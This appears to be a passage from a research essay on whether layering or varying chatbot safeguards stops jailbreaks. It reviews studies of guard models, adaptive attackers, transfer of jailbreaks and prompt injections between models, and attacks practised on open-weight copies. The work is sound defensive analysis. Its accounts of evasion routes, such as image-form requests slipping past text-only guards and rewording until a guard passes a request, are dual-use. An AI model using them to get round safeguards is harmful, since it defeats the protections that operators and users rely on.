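Ten safeguards need more testing than one. Suppose the chance that an attacker can break a safeguard is inversely proportional to the hours the publisher spends testing it, and that 1,000 hours on a single safeguard bring the chance down to 0.05. If the publisher divides the same hours equally among ten variants, the chance of breaking any one of them is 0.5. Without transfer, a successful attack opens a tenth of the shops, so the expected share is 0.05, the same as with one safeguard. Any transfer makes variety the worse choice, and at $t = 0.5$ the expected share is 0.275.

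The assumption is harsh, because testers probably find more in the first hours than in the last. If the risk falls only with the square root of the hours, each of the ten variants has a risk of about 0.16. The varied service then does better without transfer, with an expected share of 0.016, and worse at $t = 0.5$, with 0.087. When testing time is limited, the variants therefore have to differ more for variety to help.

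Faults may also be harder to find in a varied system. Hedden and Raghavan argue that when every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, discrimination is easier to detect and correct, because the outcomes depend directly on one ranking. When many algorithms interact, it is less clear which is responsible. Safeguards differ from hiring, but the publisher would similarly struggle to work out which variant had leaked and whether the others needed the same repair. Lucas and colleagues object to randomised defences partly because their faults are harder to find. A fixed defence gives the same answer every time, so testers can search systematically for inputs that defeat it.

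False refusals are a more visible drawback, and layering produces many more of them than varying safeguards between deployments. If each shop uses a different variant, each customer meets only one safeguard, and the overall rate of false refusals is the average of the individual rates. If the safeguards are layered, a question has to pass all of them. Ten layers that each independently refuse 5 per cent of harmless questions together refuse 40 per cent, by the same arithmetic that gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one open variant.

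Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this accumulation with seven safeguards around an openly available language model. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, which makes false refusals more likely than in everyday use. The model refused 8 per cent of them with no safeguard, and between 8 and 39 per cent with one safeguard at a time. The safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts, so 60 per cent were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81 per cent expected if the refusals had been independent. But when all seven ran together, the service refused 83 per cent, including 23 prompts that had been answered with each safeguard on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and in combination they caused refusals that neither caused alone. With all seven safeguards, the service also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless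 prompts.

Two safeguards that refuse the same harmless questions annoy fewer customers than two that refuse different ones, but the second adds little protection if both also miss the same jailbreaks. A safeguard that screens requests very differently is more likely to catch jailbreaks the others miss, but also more likely to refuse harmless questions they would allow. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar trade-off with intrusion detectors. If one alarm is enough to count as a detection, adding a detector never reduces the number of attacks caught, but it brings more false alarms, takes time to run and needs maintenance.

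## Experiments that combine several safeguards

In theory, a second safeguard helps to the extent that it stops attacks the first one misses. Researchers tested this on image classifiers for years before anyone measured it on chatbots, and several promising combinations failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Image classifiers trained to differ

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One system they attacked compares a classifier's answers for a picture and two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with isolated changes smoothed away. If the answers differ too much, the system reports an attack. Its designers expected the two copies to complement each other, since reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. But attackers who knew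 about the defence could make changes that survived both, and the combination was not much stronger than the colour reduction alone. The researchers also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Evading all three took barely more distortion than evading the strongest one.

Other researchers made classifiers differ on purpose. An ensemble is a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one answer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) proposed training the members to assign different probabilities to the wrong answers, so that a change to a picture that fooled one member would be less likely to fool the rest. In the original tests, the ensemble labelled 48 per cent of pictures correctly under attack.

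In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the ensemble's accuracy to zero, and most of the drop needed no new idea. The original tests had missed the ensemble's vulnerability because they searched for a successful change in only ten small steps. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 26 per cent, and taking 250 of them reduced it to 10 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues also broke two more ensembles. In one, each classifier had learned a different yes-or-no task, and accuracy fell from 57 per cent to under 5 per cent. In the other, the classifiers did their arithmetic at different levels of precision, and accuracy fell to 1.5 per cent.

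Choosing classifiers at random had similar problems. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) drew networks at random from a pool. This stopped attacks that only just fooled their original targets, but worked less well against attacks that fooled them by a wider margin.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains why Pinot and colleagues' random mixture of two classifiers had looked so strong. The usual test attacks the average of the two classifiers. If one change to a picture fools the first classifier and a different change fools the second, a compromise between the two changes may fool neither. The test then counts the picture as safe, although either change alone would succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that targets the classifiers in turn, and the mixture did worse against it than a single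 classifier trained on examples of attacks.

The pattern has continued. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a newer method that combines predictions from several stages of one network at several resolutions. They cut its accuracy under attack from 62 to 11 per cent on one standard image dataset and from 48 to 14 per cent on another. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the standard defence, though it lists many studies on making ensemble members dissimilar.

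Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues got a more encouraging result with three pools of classifiers for handwritten digits. The classifiers in the least varied pool differed only in their random starting values. Those in the middle pool also differed in their training, and those in the most varied pool differed in network design as well. The attacker looked for a change that fooled as many classifiers as possible, then repeated the search on the classifiers it had not yet fooled. The most varied pool took the largest number of distinct attacks to break, even when the attacker could make larger changes.

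Handwritten digits are an easy task, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to harder ones. But each classifier in the pool answers separately, as each deployment would, so the attacker has to keep finding new changes. The failed ensembles gave one joint answer, so a single successful change was enough to defeat them.

### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a much more detailed test, on combined safeguards for a language model. They protected Vicuna-7B, an openly available model from 2023, and tried to get it to answer 100 harmful requests. Their seven safeguards were:

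- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- an anomaly filter, which blocks odd-looking text without using a model
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes, small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity at an early and a middle layer
- a refusal prompt, a standing instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse
- a scrambler, which garbles several copies of the request and returns an answer typical of the majority

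Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people tend to merge:

1. Are the same harmful requests reachable past each safeguard, if the attacker can tailor a prompt to each one?
2. Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
3. What gets through the assembled system?

Two safeguards can both let the same secret through without failing on the same prompt. Suppose a reader gets the culprit's name past the publisher's filter with one question and past its guard model with another. The guard model might have blocked the question that passed the filter, and the filter might have blocked the other. A third wording might still pass both when the publisher runs them together. The two-layer formula requires knowing whether the safeguards fail on the same prompt, but testers who attack each safeguard separately learn only whether the same secret can be reached past both.

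### A baseline for shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search that tailored prompts to each safeguard to find which requests could get past it, and repeated everything three times. They then calculated a correlation for each pair of safeguards. A value of 1 would mean that the attacker succeeded on exactly the same requests against both, and 0 would mean no relation. For the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

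Two safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others whatever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore compared separate runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. None of this agreement could come from a weakness that safeguards share, so a pair of safeguards would need a correlation above this baseline to suggest a common flaw.

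No pair's correlation was clearly above the baseline of 0.620. Five pairs exceeded it, but by at most 0.026, much less than the baseline varied from run to run. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's explanation of why independently built systems fail together. Here, the requests that often succeed against the undefended model correspond to the hard-to-detect attacks in their explanation.

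The safeguards are still not independent, so an operator who assumed they were would overestimate the benefit of combining them. But much of what they have in common comes from the chatbot they protect, so replacing one of them with a different type might not make their failures much less alike.

The figures also depend on who decides whether an answer is harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the judge, and one of them then read 618 of the answers, mostly ones on which the model had been inconsistent or had refused to give a verdict. He or she counted more of them as harmful than the model had. With those labels, the baseline fell slightly, to 0.594, and none of the fifteen pairs exceeded it.

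### The best safeguard depended on the attack

The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard against the automated search, cutting the attacker's success rate from 74 to 3 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model read the chatbot's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attacker tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search, and succeeded much less often than the search against every safeguard except the guard model.

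| Safeguard | Success of the automated search | Success of the rewriting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Scrambler | 65% | 19% |
| Each of the other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |

The search assembled its prompts from stock sentences, and the guard model classified them as jailbreaks. The guard model gave almost no protection against the rewriting attacker, which reworded the request itself until the guard model classified it as harmless.

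The refusal prompt, by contrast, was useless against the search but was the best safeguard against rewriting. An operator who had tested only with the search would have kept the guard model and discarded the refusal prompt. This is the study's best argument for combining different kinds of safeguards. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed did not pair the guard model and the refusal prompt in any of the four combinations they assembled, and a rewriting attacker with more attempts might also have overcome the refusal prompt.

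The likelihood filter was even more specialised. It stopped every prompt that contained an unreadable string of characters, which older automated attacks often produce, but none of the fluent prompts from the search.

### The transfer table as an infection matrix

Alotaibi and Ahmed next checked whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts. They took the 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model, and tried every prompt on every safeguard. The resulting table can be read as an infection matrix, with prompts as parasites and safeguards as hosts. (The comparison is an inference; Alotaibi and Ahmed do not mention parasites.) Five of the seven safeguards are enough to show the pattern:

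| Prompts tailored to | Likelihood filter | Middle probe | Refusal prompt | Scrambler | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | **68%** | 68% | 71% | 58% | 2% |
| Middle probe | 73% | **73%** | 72% | 49% | 2% |
| Refusal prompt | 73% | 73% | **79%** | 64% | 1% |
| Scrambler | 74% | 59% | 61% | **60%** | 1% |
| Guard model | 78% | 77% | 76% | 55% | **3%** |

The figures in bold hardly differ from the rest, whereas under matching alleles they would be high and the rest close to zero. If we leave out the guard model and count the undefended model as one more host, prompts succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time against the system they were tailored to and 69.5 per cent against the others. At face value, nearly every prompt behaves like a universal parasite, and only the guard model resists. An operator who gave each deployment a different one of the remaining safeguards would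 have gained almost nothing.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that four of the seven safeguards barely changed the system. Of the 800 prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, the anomaly filter blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30, so the tests of these four safeguards were mostly tests of the same unprotected chatbot.

The table therefore cannot show how well attacks transfer between safeguards that work. There is only weak evidence of specialisation among the safeguards that did alter the chatbot's answers. Prompts tailored to the refusal prompt did 9 percentage points better against it than other prompts did, and those tailored to the scrambler did 3 points better against it. Both figures come from a single run. A more useful test would need several safeguards that each stop a large share of attacks, and this set contained only one.

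### What the assembled layers let through

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards as a single system. They left out the guard model so that the other layers would have something to block. Together, the six remaining layers let through 57 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 65 per cent for the best of the six alone. If the layers had failed independently, about 14 per cent would have got through, which is the product of their separate rates.

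They made a better prediction than one that assumes the layers fail independently. They counted the requests on which every layer had failed when attacked separately, which came to 47 per cent. The assembled system failed on more requests than that, so it achieved less than half of the improvement over the best layer that an operator would have expected. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger layer alone.

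Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers, but luck in the attack could explain much of it. If two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74 per cent of requests, with the baseline correlation of 0.62, the two-layer formula would predict that both succeed on the same request only about 67 per cent of the time, even though there is no safeguard to get past. The formula gives the same prediction for the two probes together, although neither probe blocked any of the prompts tailored to it. When the probes were combined, they let through 75 per cent, about the same as the undefended model. The predicted protection therefore seems to come from the attacker's bad luck in separate runs.

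The seven layers together, including the guard model, admitted 2 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 3 per cent for the guard model alone. This difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped. Adding them to the guard model raised the refusal rate for harmless test requests from 26 per cent to 83 per cent. Without the guard model, the six layers refused 82 per cent of harmless requests and still admitted more than half of the harmful ones.

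Operators of a real service would presumably notice such a high refusal rate and adjust the layers, but careful tuning may not prevent it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable filter to block about 1 per cent of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. At the same setting, the middle probe blocked 26 per cent of the harmless test requests, which resemble harmful requests more closely than the ordinary instructions do.

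A repeat of the experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, also from 2023, which refuses more readily. With no safeguards, the search succeeded on only 15 per cent of requests. Six layers reduced this to 6 per cent, no better than the 5 per cent for the refusal prompt alone. All seven layers together stopped all 300 attempts, but they also refused all 100 harmless requests, half of which the model had refused without safeguards. The attack succeeded too rarely to give a stable baseline for measuring shared failure.

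This method can measure correlated failure only when safeguards sometimes fail, which is why Alotaibi and Ahmed chose an easily jailbroken model as their main case. Both models they tested are old and small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The attacks used single messages rather than conversations. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current services, but any test of whether safeguards share weaknesses needs a baseline.

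### Combinations of guard models

Since one guard model provided nearly all the protection in that study, an obvious next step is to combine several. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences, alone and in combination. When guard models checked the chatbot's answers, Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67 per cent and WildGuard alone by 71 per cent. Together they reduced it by 84 per cent, and adding two more guards increased the reduction only to 88 per cent.

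If Llama Guard and WildGuard had failed independently, the two alone would have stopped about 90 per cent of attacks. WildGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that got past Llama Guard, rather than the 71 per cent expected from independent failures. The comparison is approximate because the figures are averages over several attacks and two chatbots. Combining the two still helped substantially despite the overlap in their failures, unlike in Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs, where one or both safeguards did very little.

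Luo and Han also tested their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The largest combination used two guards on the request, a safety reminder in the prompt and three guards on the answer.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Two guards on the request | 85–90% | 1.2% |
| Guards on the request and the answer, with a reminder | 96–100% | 7.6–8.0% |

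Without the safeguards, neither chatbot refused any of these 250 harmless requests. The share refused with them is still far below the 83 per cent in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. The two experiments used different test requests, but Luo and Han had also discarded combinations that made the chatbots' ordinary answers much worse before testing the rest against attacks. Layering safeguards need not make a service unusable if the operator chooses them for their combined effect on harmless requests.

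The protection is harder to judge, because Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on chatbots with no added safeguards, which they acknowledge could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3 per cent of harmful requests at first, but 19 per cent when the style of attack changed, so a reduction of 96 per cent against a chosen set of attacks may not last.

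Guard models can also miss the same attacks because none of them can read the input's format, however well they judge text. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 harmful requests first as text and then as images of that text. WildGuard blocked all 100 text versions and Llama Guard blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the images, because neither can read images. A guard model that can read images blocked 99 of each.

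The consequences depended on the chatbot. On one that readily answered such requests, image attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time with no guard, 59 and 61 per cent with the two text-only guards, and 2 per cent with the guard that reads images. Layering the two text-only guards would have left images unchecked, even though the guards came from different developers. The guard that reads images also handled text well enough to replace both, so variety was not the only solution.

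Zhang and colleagues' main concern is that tests credit guard models with refusals made by the chatbot itself. When attackers disguised their text requests, WildGuard produced only 41 to 45 per cent of the protected system's refusals. Its share rose to 99 per cent when the testers gave it the undisguised request, which no real service could do. A guard model that appears to add a strong second layer may therefore owe much of its measured success to the chatbot's own refusals, or to information it would not have in a real service.

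### An attacker with ten attempts

Defences that look strong against a fixed list of prompts often fail when attackers can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) reported that none of 12 published defences for language models withstood strong adaptive attacks. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. Layered defences can also fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that other researchers have defeated a layered system by breaking its stages in sequence.

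*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how much less effective a combination of safeguards becomes when the attacker can try again. The experiment used 300 harmful requests and two chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One safeguard adds a safety reminder after the user's message. Another marks the message as data containing no instructions the chatbot should follow. The layered defence uses both, then has the chatbot reread its answer without the user's message and check it for harm. The attacker was another language model with up to ten attempts at each request.

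| Safeguards | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus the answer check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest rate in every column, although its lead over the reminder alone on Llama with ten attempts could be chance. The fixed prompts gave a misleading ranking because they showed almost no difference between the reminder and the marking on Llama, where the adaptive attacker got past the marking about twice as often as the reminder.

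Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests, fixed prompts got past Qwen's layered defence 11 times. An attacker with ten attempts per request who never saw the replies succeeded on 41 requests, and one who read them succeeded on 48.

The experiment also gives some evidence that adding a different kind of safeguard helps more than adding a similar one. With fixed prompts on Qwen, marking alone let through 20.3 per cent of attacks. Adding the reminder lowered this to 18.3 per cent, and adding the answer check lowered it to 9.7 per cent. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the marking and the reminder share a weakness because both rely on the chatbot obeying an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The answer check avoids this weakness because it is not given that text.

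Their other evidence for a shared weakness is less convincing. With ten attempts on Qwen, 73 per cent of the requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder. But 60 per cent of all requests got past the reminder, so the correlation is only about 0.3. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack with different random choices, about a quarter of the outcomes changed, which for the undefended chatbot implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between runs. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's standard, the overlap between the two safeguards is no greater than the overlap between two runs of the attack with no safeguards.

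The answer check also caused fewer false refusals than the two similar layers. On 250 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, the layered defence raised the refusal rate from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. The answer check accounted for only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A safeguard that works differently from the others may still be likely to refuse different harmless requests.

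The answer check depends on how well the chatbot can recognise harm in its own writing. This may be one reason the same layered defence let through 45.0 per cent of requests on Qwen and 11.7 per cent on Llama. Using a separate guard model for the check would remove that dependence but would require running another model.

One layer can undermine the rest, as happened in an earlier version of the defence. To avoid affecting harmless users, Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. It labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. The remaining safeguards were not applied to these requests, so the final version protects every request.

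### Safeguards that change

An operator can also change the defence from one request to the next, or update it after each new attack. *Guardians and Offenders*, a 2025 survey, describes a 2023 defence that chooses at random among several language models and reduced attack success from 37.5 per cent to zero. The result would be much more impressive if it held against attackers who try many times, since retrying weakens any random defence.

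Other defences learn from attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guard models blocked as few as 12 per cent of jailbreaks of kinds not in their training data. Its own guard detects requests unlike those it was trained on and updates itself on them. It recognised 96 per cent of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and within a median of two updates it blocked all the attacks in the test. Llama Guard, trained in the same way, took twice as long.

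The attacks came from a dataset built with ten existing jailbreak methods. Catching up with a known method is useful, but a real attacker would respond to the update. Testing on existing methods therefore cannot show whether the guard learns faster than attackers find new ones, which is the important question in a Red Queen contest.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and keeps an external memory of safety rules. The memory starts empty, and the system adds rules based on the jailbreak attempts it encounters. The tests of *GuardrailAgent* (2026), another defence, include attacks that refine their prompts using feedback from the target model, which more closely matches how a persistent attacker behaves.

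Updates of this kind do not make deployments differ from one another if every copy receives the same update. Copies that learned only from their own attackers would diverge, as in a coevolutionary chase, but each would lack protection from attacks already seen elsewhere.

A guard that is updated to catch new attacks must still catch old ones, because attackers can reuse old jailbreaks. *AdaptiveGuard* measured a related problem, which is whether updates made its guard worse at classifying the ordinary requests it had originally learned to classify. After the updates, the guard scored 85 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms, while the updated Llama Guard scored 80 per cent.

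## Measurements of how attacks transfer between models

An operator can vary the language model as well as the safeguards, so that some of the bookshops run a chatbot from one developer and some from another. A rare model has an advantage only if jailbreaks made for the common ones fail on it, so the value of this variety depends mostly on the transfer probability.

### What counts as transfer

To measure transfer, researchers take jailbreaks that worked on one model, the source, and try them unchanged on another, the target. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the results need a baseline from repeated attacks on the same model. If a set of jailbreaks works on 50 per cent of tries when repeated against its source and 40 per cent against the target, changing the model has protected very little, even though 40 per cent looks moderate without the baseline.

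Measured transfer also depends on the judge used to score the answers. A jailbroken model sometimes gives a harmless or useless answer instead of refusing, and a judge that counts every such answer as a success will overstate transfer.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and the jailbreak counts as a success if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher.

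Angell and colleagues measured how similar models are using 10,000 harmless prompts. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and prompts that the model treats alike have representations close together. For each model, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt. The similarity score for two models is the number of neighbour pairs that both models list, divided by the number that at least one of them lists. If the two models' lists have 50 of their 100 entries in common, the score is 50/150, or one third. Scores above 0.5, which require about two thirds of the entries to match, were rare.

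The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then averaged the scores for the two directions between each pair of models.

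Highly similar models never showed weak transfer on this measure, but some dissimilar pairs still showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. An operator should therefore expect two similar models to share jailbreaks, but two dissimilar models may share them too.

This measure doesn't give the probability that a jailbreak transfers. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the pair would get a perfect score even though almost every jailbreak had failed. The result is better evidence that attackers can test jailbreaks on a similar model to learn which ones are worth trying on the target.

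Jailbreaks transferred better after Angell and colleagues made the source model more similar to the target, which supports the view that similarity causes transfer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' result for models with a shared teacher also supports this view.

How well a jailbreak transfers depends on the type of jailbreak as well as on the models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the Angell study, found that jailbreaks that give the model a persona to play transferred far more often than those written in a cipher. It suggests that this is because ordinary language exploits what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model.

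### Attacks that beat the strongest models

Averaging the two directions of transfer hides a large asymmetry. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues measured it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), using attacks from a public competition. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks in the strict sense: the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, which somebody else's AI agent reads and obeys. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

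| Attacks that had broken | Success when rerun on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

When the researchers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 therefore succeeded on many other models about as often as attacks usually do when rerun on the model they first broke.

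These results look much more like the gene-for-gene model than the matching-alleles model if we treat them as an infection matrix. This is an inference, since Dziemian and colleagues make no comparison with parasites. Attacks that can beat the most resistant model can also beat most of the others, while attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. Rarity would then give a model little protection. A rare but weak model is open to attacks made for almost any other model, so an operator who added it for variety would mostly be adding an easy target.

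Some details weaken this conclusion. Only 44 of the rerun attacks had originally broken Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an approach that had worked on one model for use on the next, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer.

One participant in the competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on nine models. They are about the closest thing in these data to a universal parasite. But the researchers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL and did not transfer to any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private).

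An earlier competition, with nearly 2,000 participants and 22 models, found the same asymmetry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, which creates a risk of "correlated failures". The results don't establish why, since models from one developer may have similar training data and safety training, and may sometimes be built from the same earlier model.

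The asymmetry also appears with automated jailbreaks. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 attack strings for each of four small models. Strings made for a Llama model with stronger safety training worked better on a Qwen model than strings made for the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

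Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether an attack string would transfer between them. A better predictor was how far the string pushed the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusal. Such a string weakens refusal in general rather than exploiting a gap in the model's knowledge of one topic. The anti-CRISPR gene gave viruses a similar advantage.

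### Practising on a copy

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. An attacker can then run an exact copy privately, where nobody monitors or limits their attempts and they have no account to lose. This makes bans deter attackers much less, because an attacker contacts the real service only after finding a jailbreak that works on the copy.

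The problem also affects companies that keep their weights secret but started from a public model. Many companies fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on their own examples. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether the resulting models inherit the weaknesses of their base. They made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight downloadable models, using different collections of general instructions, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

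Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally transferred better to a model when they were prepared on its own base model than on an unrelated one. Models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks prepared on their base even after further training on human preferences and after compression. Using an unrelated base gave only partial protection, because attacks between many of these pairs of models still had success rates above 60 per cent. The attack was designed to transfer, so ordinary jailbreaks would probably do less well.

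They also tested a way to make a private copy differ from the public one. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights without changing any of its answers. For models descended from one version of Llama, this reduced the attack's success rate from 69.6 to 18.2 per cent. The size of the effect is surprising, because any protection has to come from fine-tuning proceeding differently on the altered weights.

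If this holds up, companies could easily create variety by each altering their copy differently. Tan and colleagues came close to testing this with an attacker who guessed by altering the public base at random, then fine-tuned it and prepared jailbreaks on the result. The best of ten guesses succeeded 29.9 per cent of the time, averaged over three base models. But this attacker could not send prompts to the finished service, whereas users of a real chatbot can.

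*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images which jailbreak a vision-language model, one that accepts pictures as well as text, often fail after the model is fully fine-tuned. But the underlying weakness remained, and an attack designed with fine-tuning in mind could still exploit it.

### Many names, few base models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new models derived from these were built on Alibaba's Qwen family, up from 1 per cent in January 2024. Another 11 per cent were built on Meta's Llama.

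A simple calculation shows what such concentration could mean. Suppose that jailbreaks always transfer within a family and never between families. A jailbreak made for a randomly chosen new model would then open, on average, at least

$$0.69^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.49$$

of the new models. There might be thousands of names to choose from, but they would protect about as well as two equally common variants.

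Both assumptions are too simple. Qwen is a family of many models rather than a single base, so transfer within it is unlikely to be perfect. The experiments above also show a good deal of transfer between families. A family's share of new models also differs from its share of use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek handled 31 per cent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand counted in January 2026, and Xiaomi 27 per cent. Hugging Face may record a single download for a model that a company then serves to millions of people.

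A product's name may not reveal which model it was derived from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of derivation away from the original. If the publisher bought chatbots from ten suppliers, several might be derived from the same Qwen model, and an attacker could practise on that model before attacking them.

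A safeguard can also come from the same model family as the chatbot it protects. For example, Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama model, and a company might use it to protect a Llama chatbot. The two layers might then share some weaknesses, but none of these studies tested that.

### When attacks do not transfer

Transfer can also fail almost completely. A study of more than 40 vision-language models, summarised by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that an image optimised to jailbreak one model transferred little or not at all to any other. Optimising the image against several models at once did not help it jailbreak models outside that group.

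*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that text jailbreaks transfer between models more readily than image jailbreaks because of how models process each kind of input. Models receive text in much the same form, so a written jailbreak keeps its meaning across all of them. Each model has its own component for converting images into its internal representation, so a change to an image that works on one model may have no useful effect on another.

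The researchers tested this explanation with attacks that directly altered a model's internal representations. In language models, these attacks could jailbreak the model they targeted but failed to transfer to others. They did transfer between vision-language models whose internal representations were sufficiently alike. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, applies the explanation to the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer.

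Using chatbots with different internal representations protects an operator against attacks that depend on those representations, but much less against persuasive text, which every model can process. This may be why image jailbreaks almost never transferred in the study of 40 models, while the best text attacks in the competition transferred to nearly every model.

### Using transfer as a warning

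A jailbreak that transfers easily also gives the defender a chance to detect it on a model that doesn't matter. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a safeguard on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. A very small language model, the draft model, writes 20 answers to the user's prompt. Nobody sees these answers.
2. A guard model reads the prompt together with each draft and labels the draft safe or unsafe.
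3. If more than 15 per cent of the drafts are unsafe, the system refuses the request.
4. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model, which answers the user.

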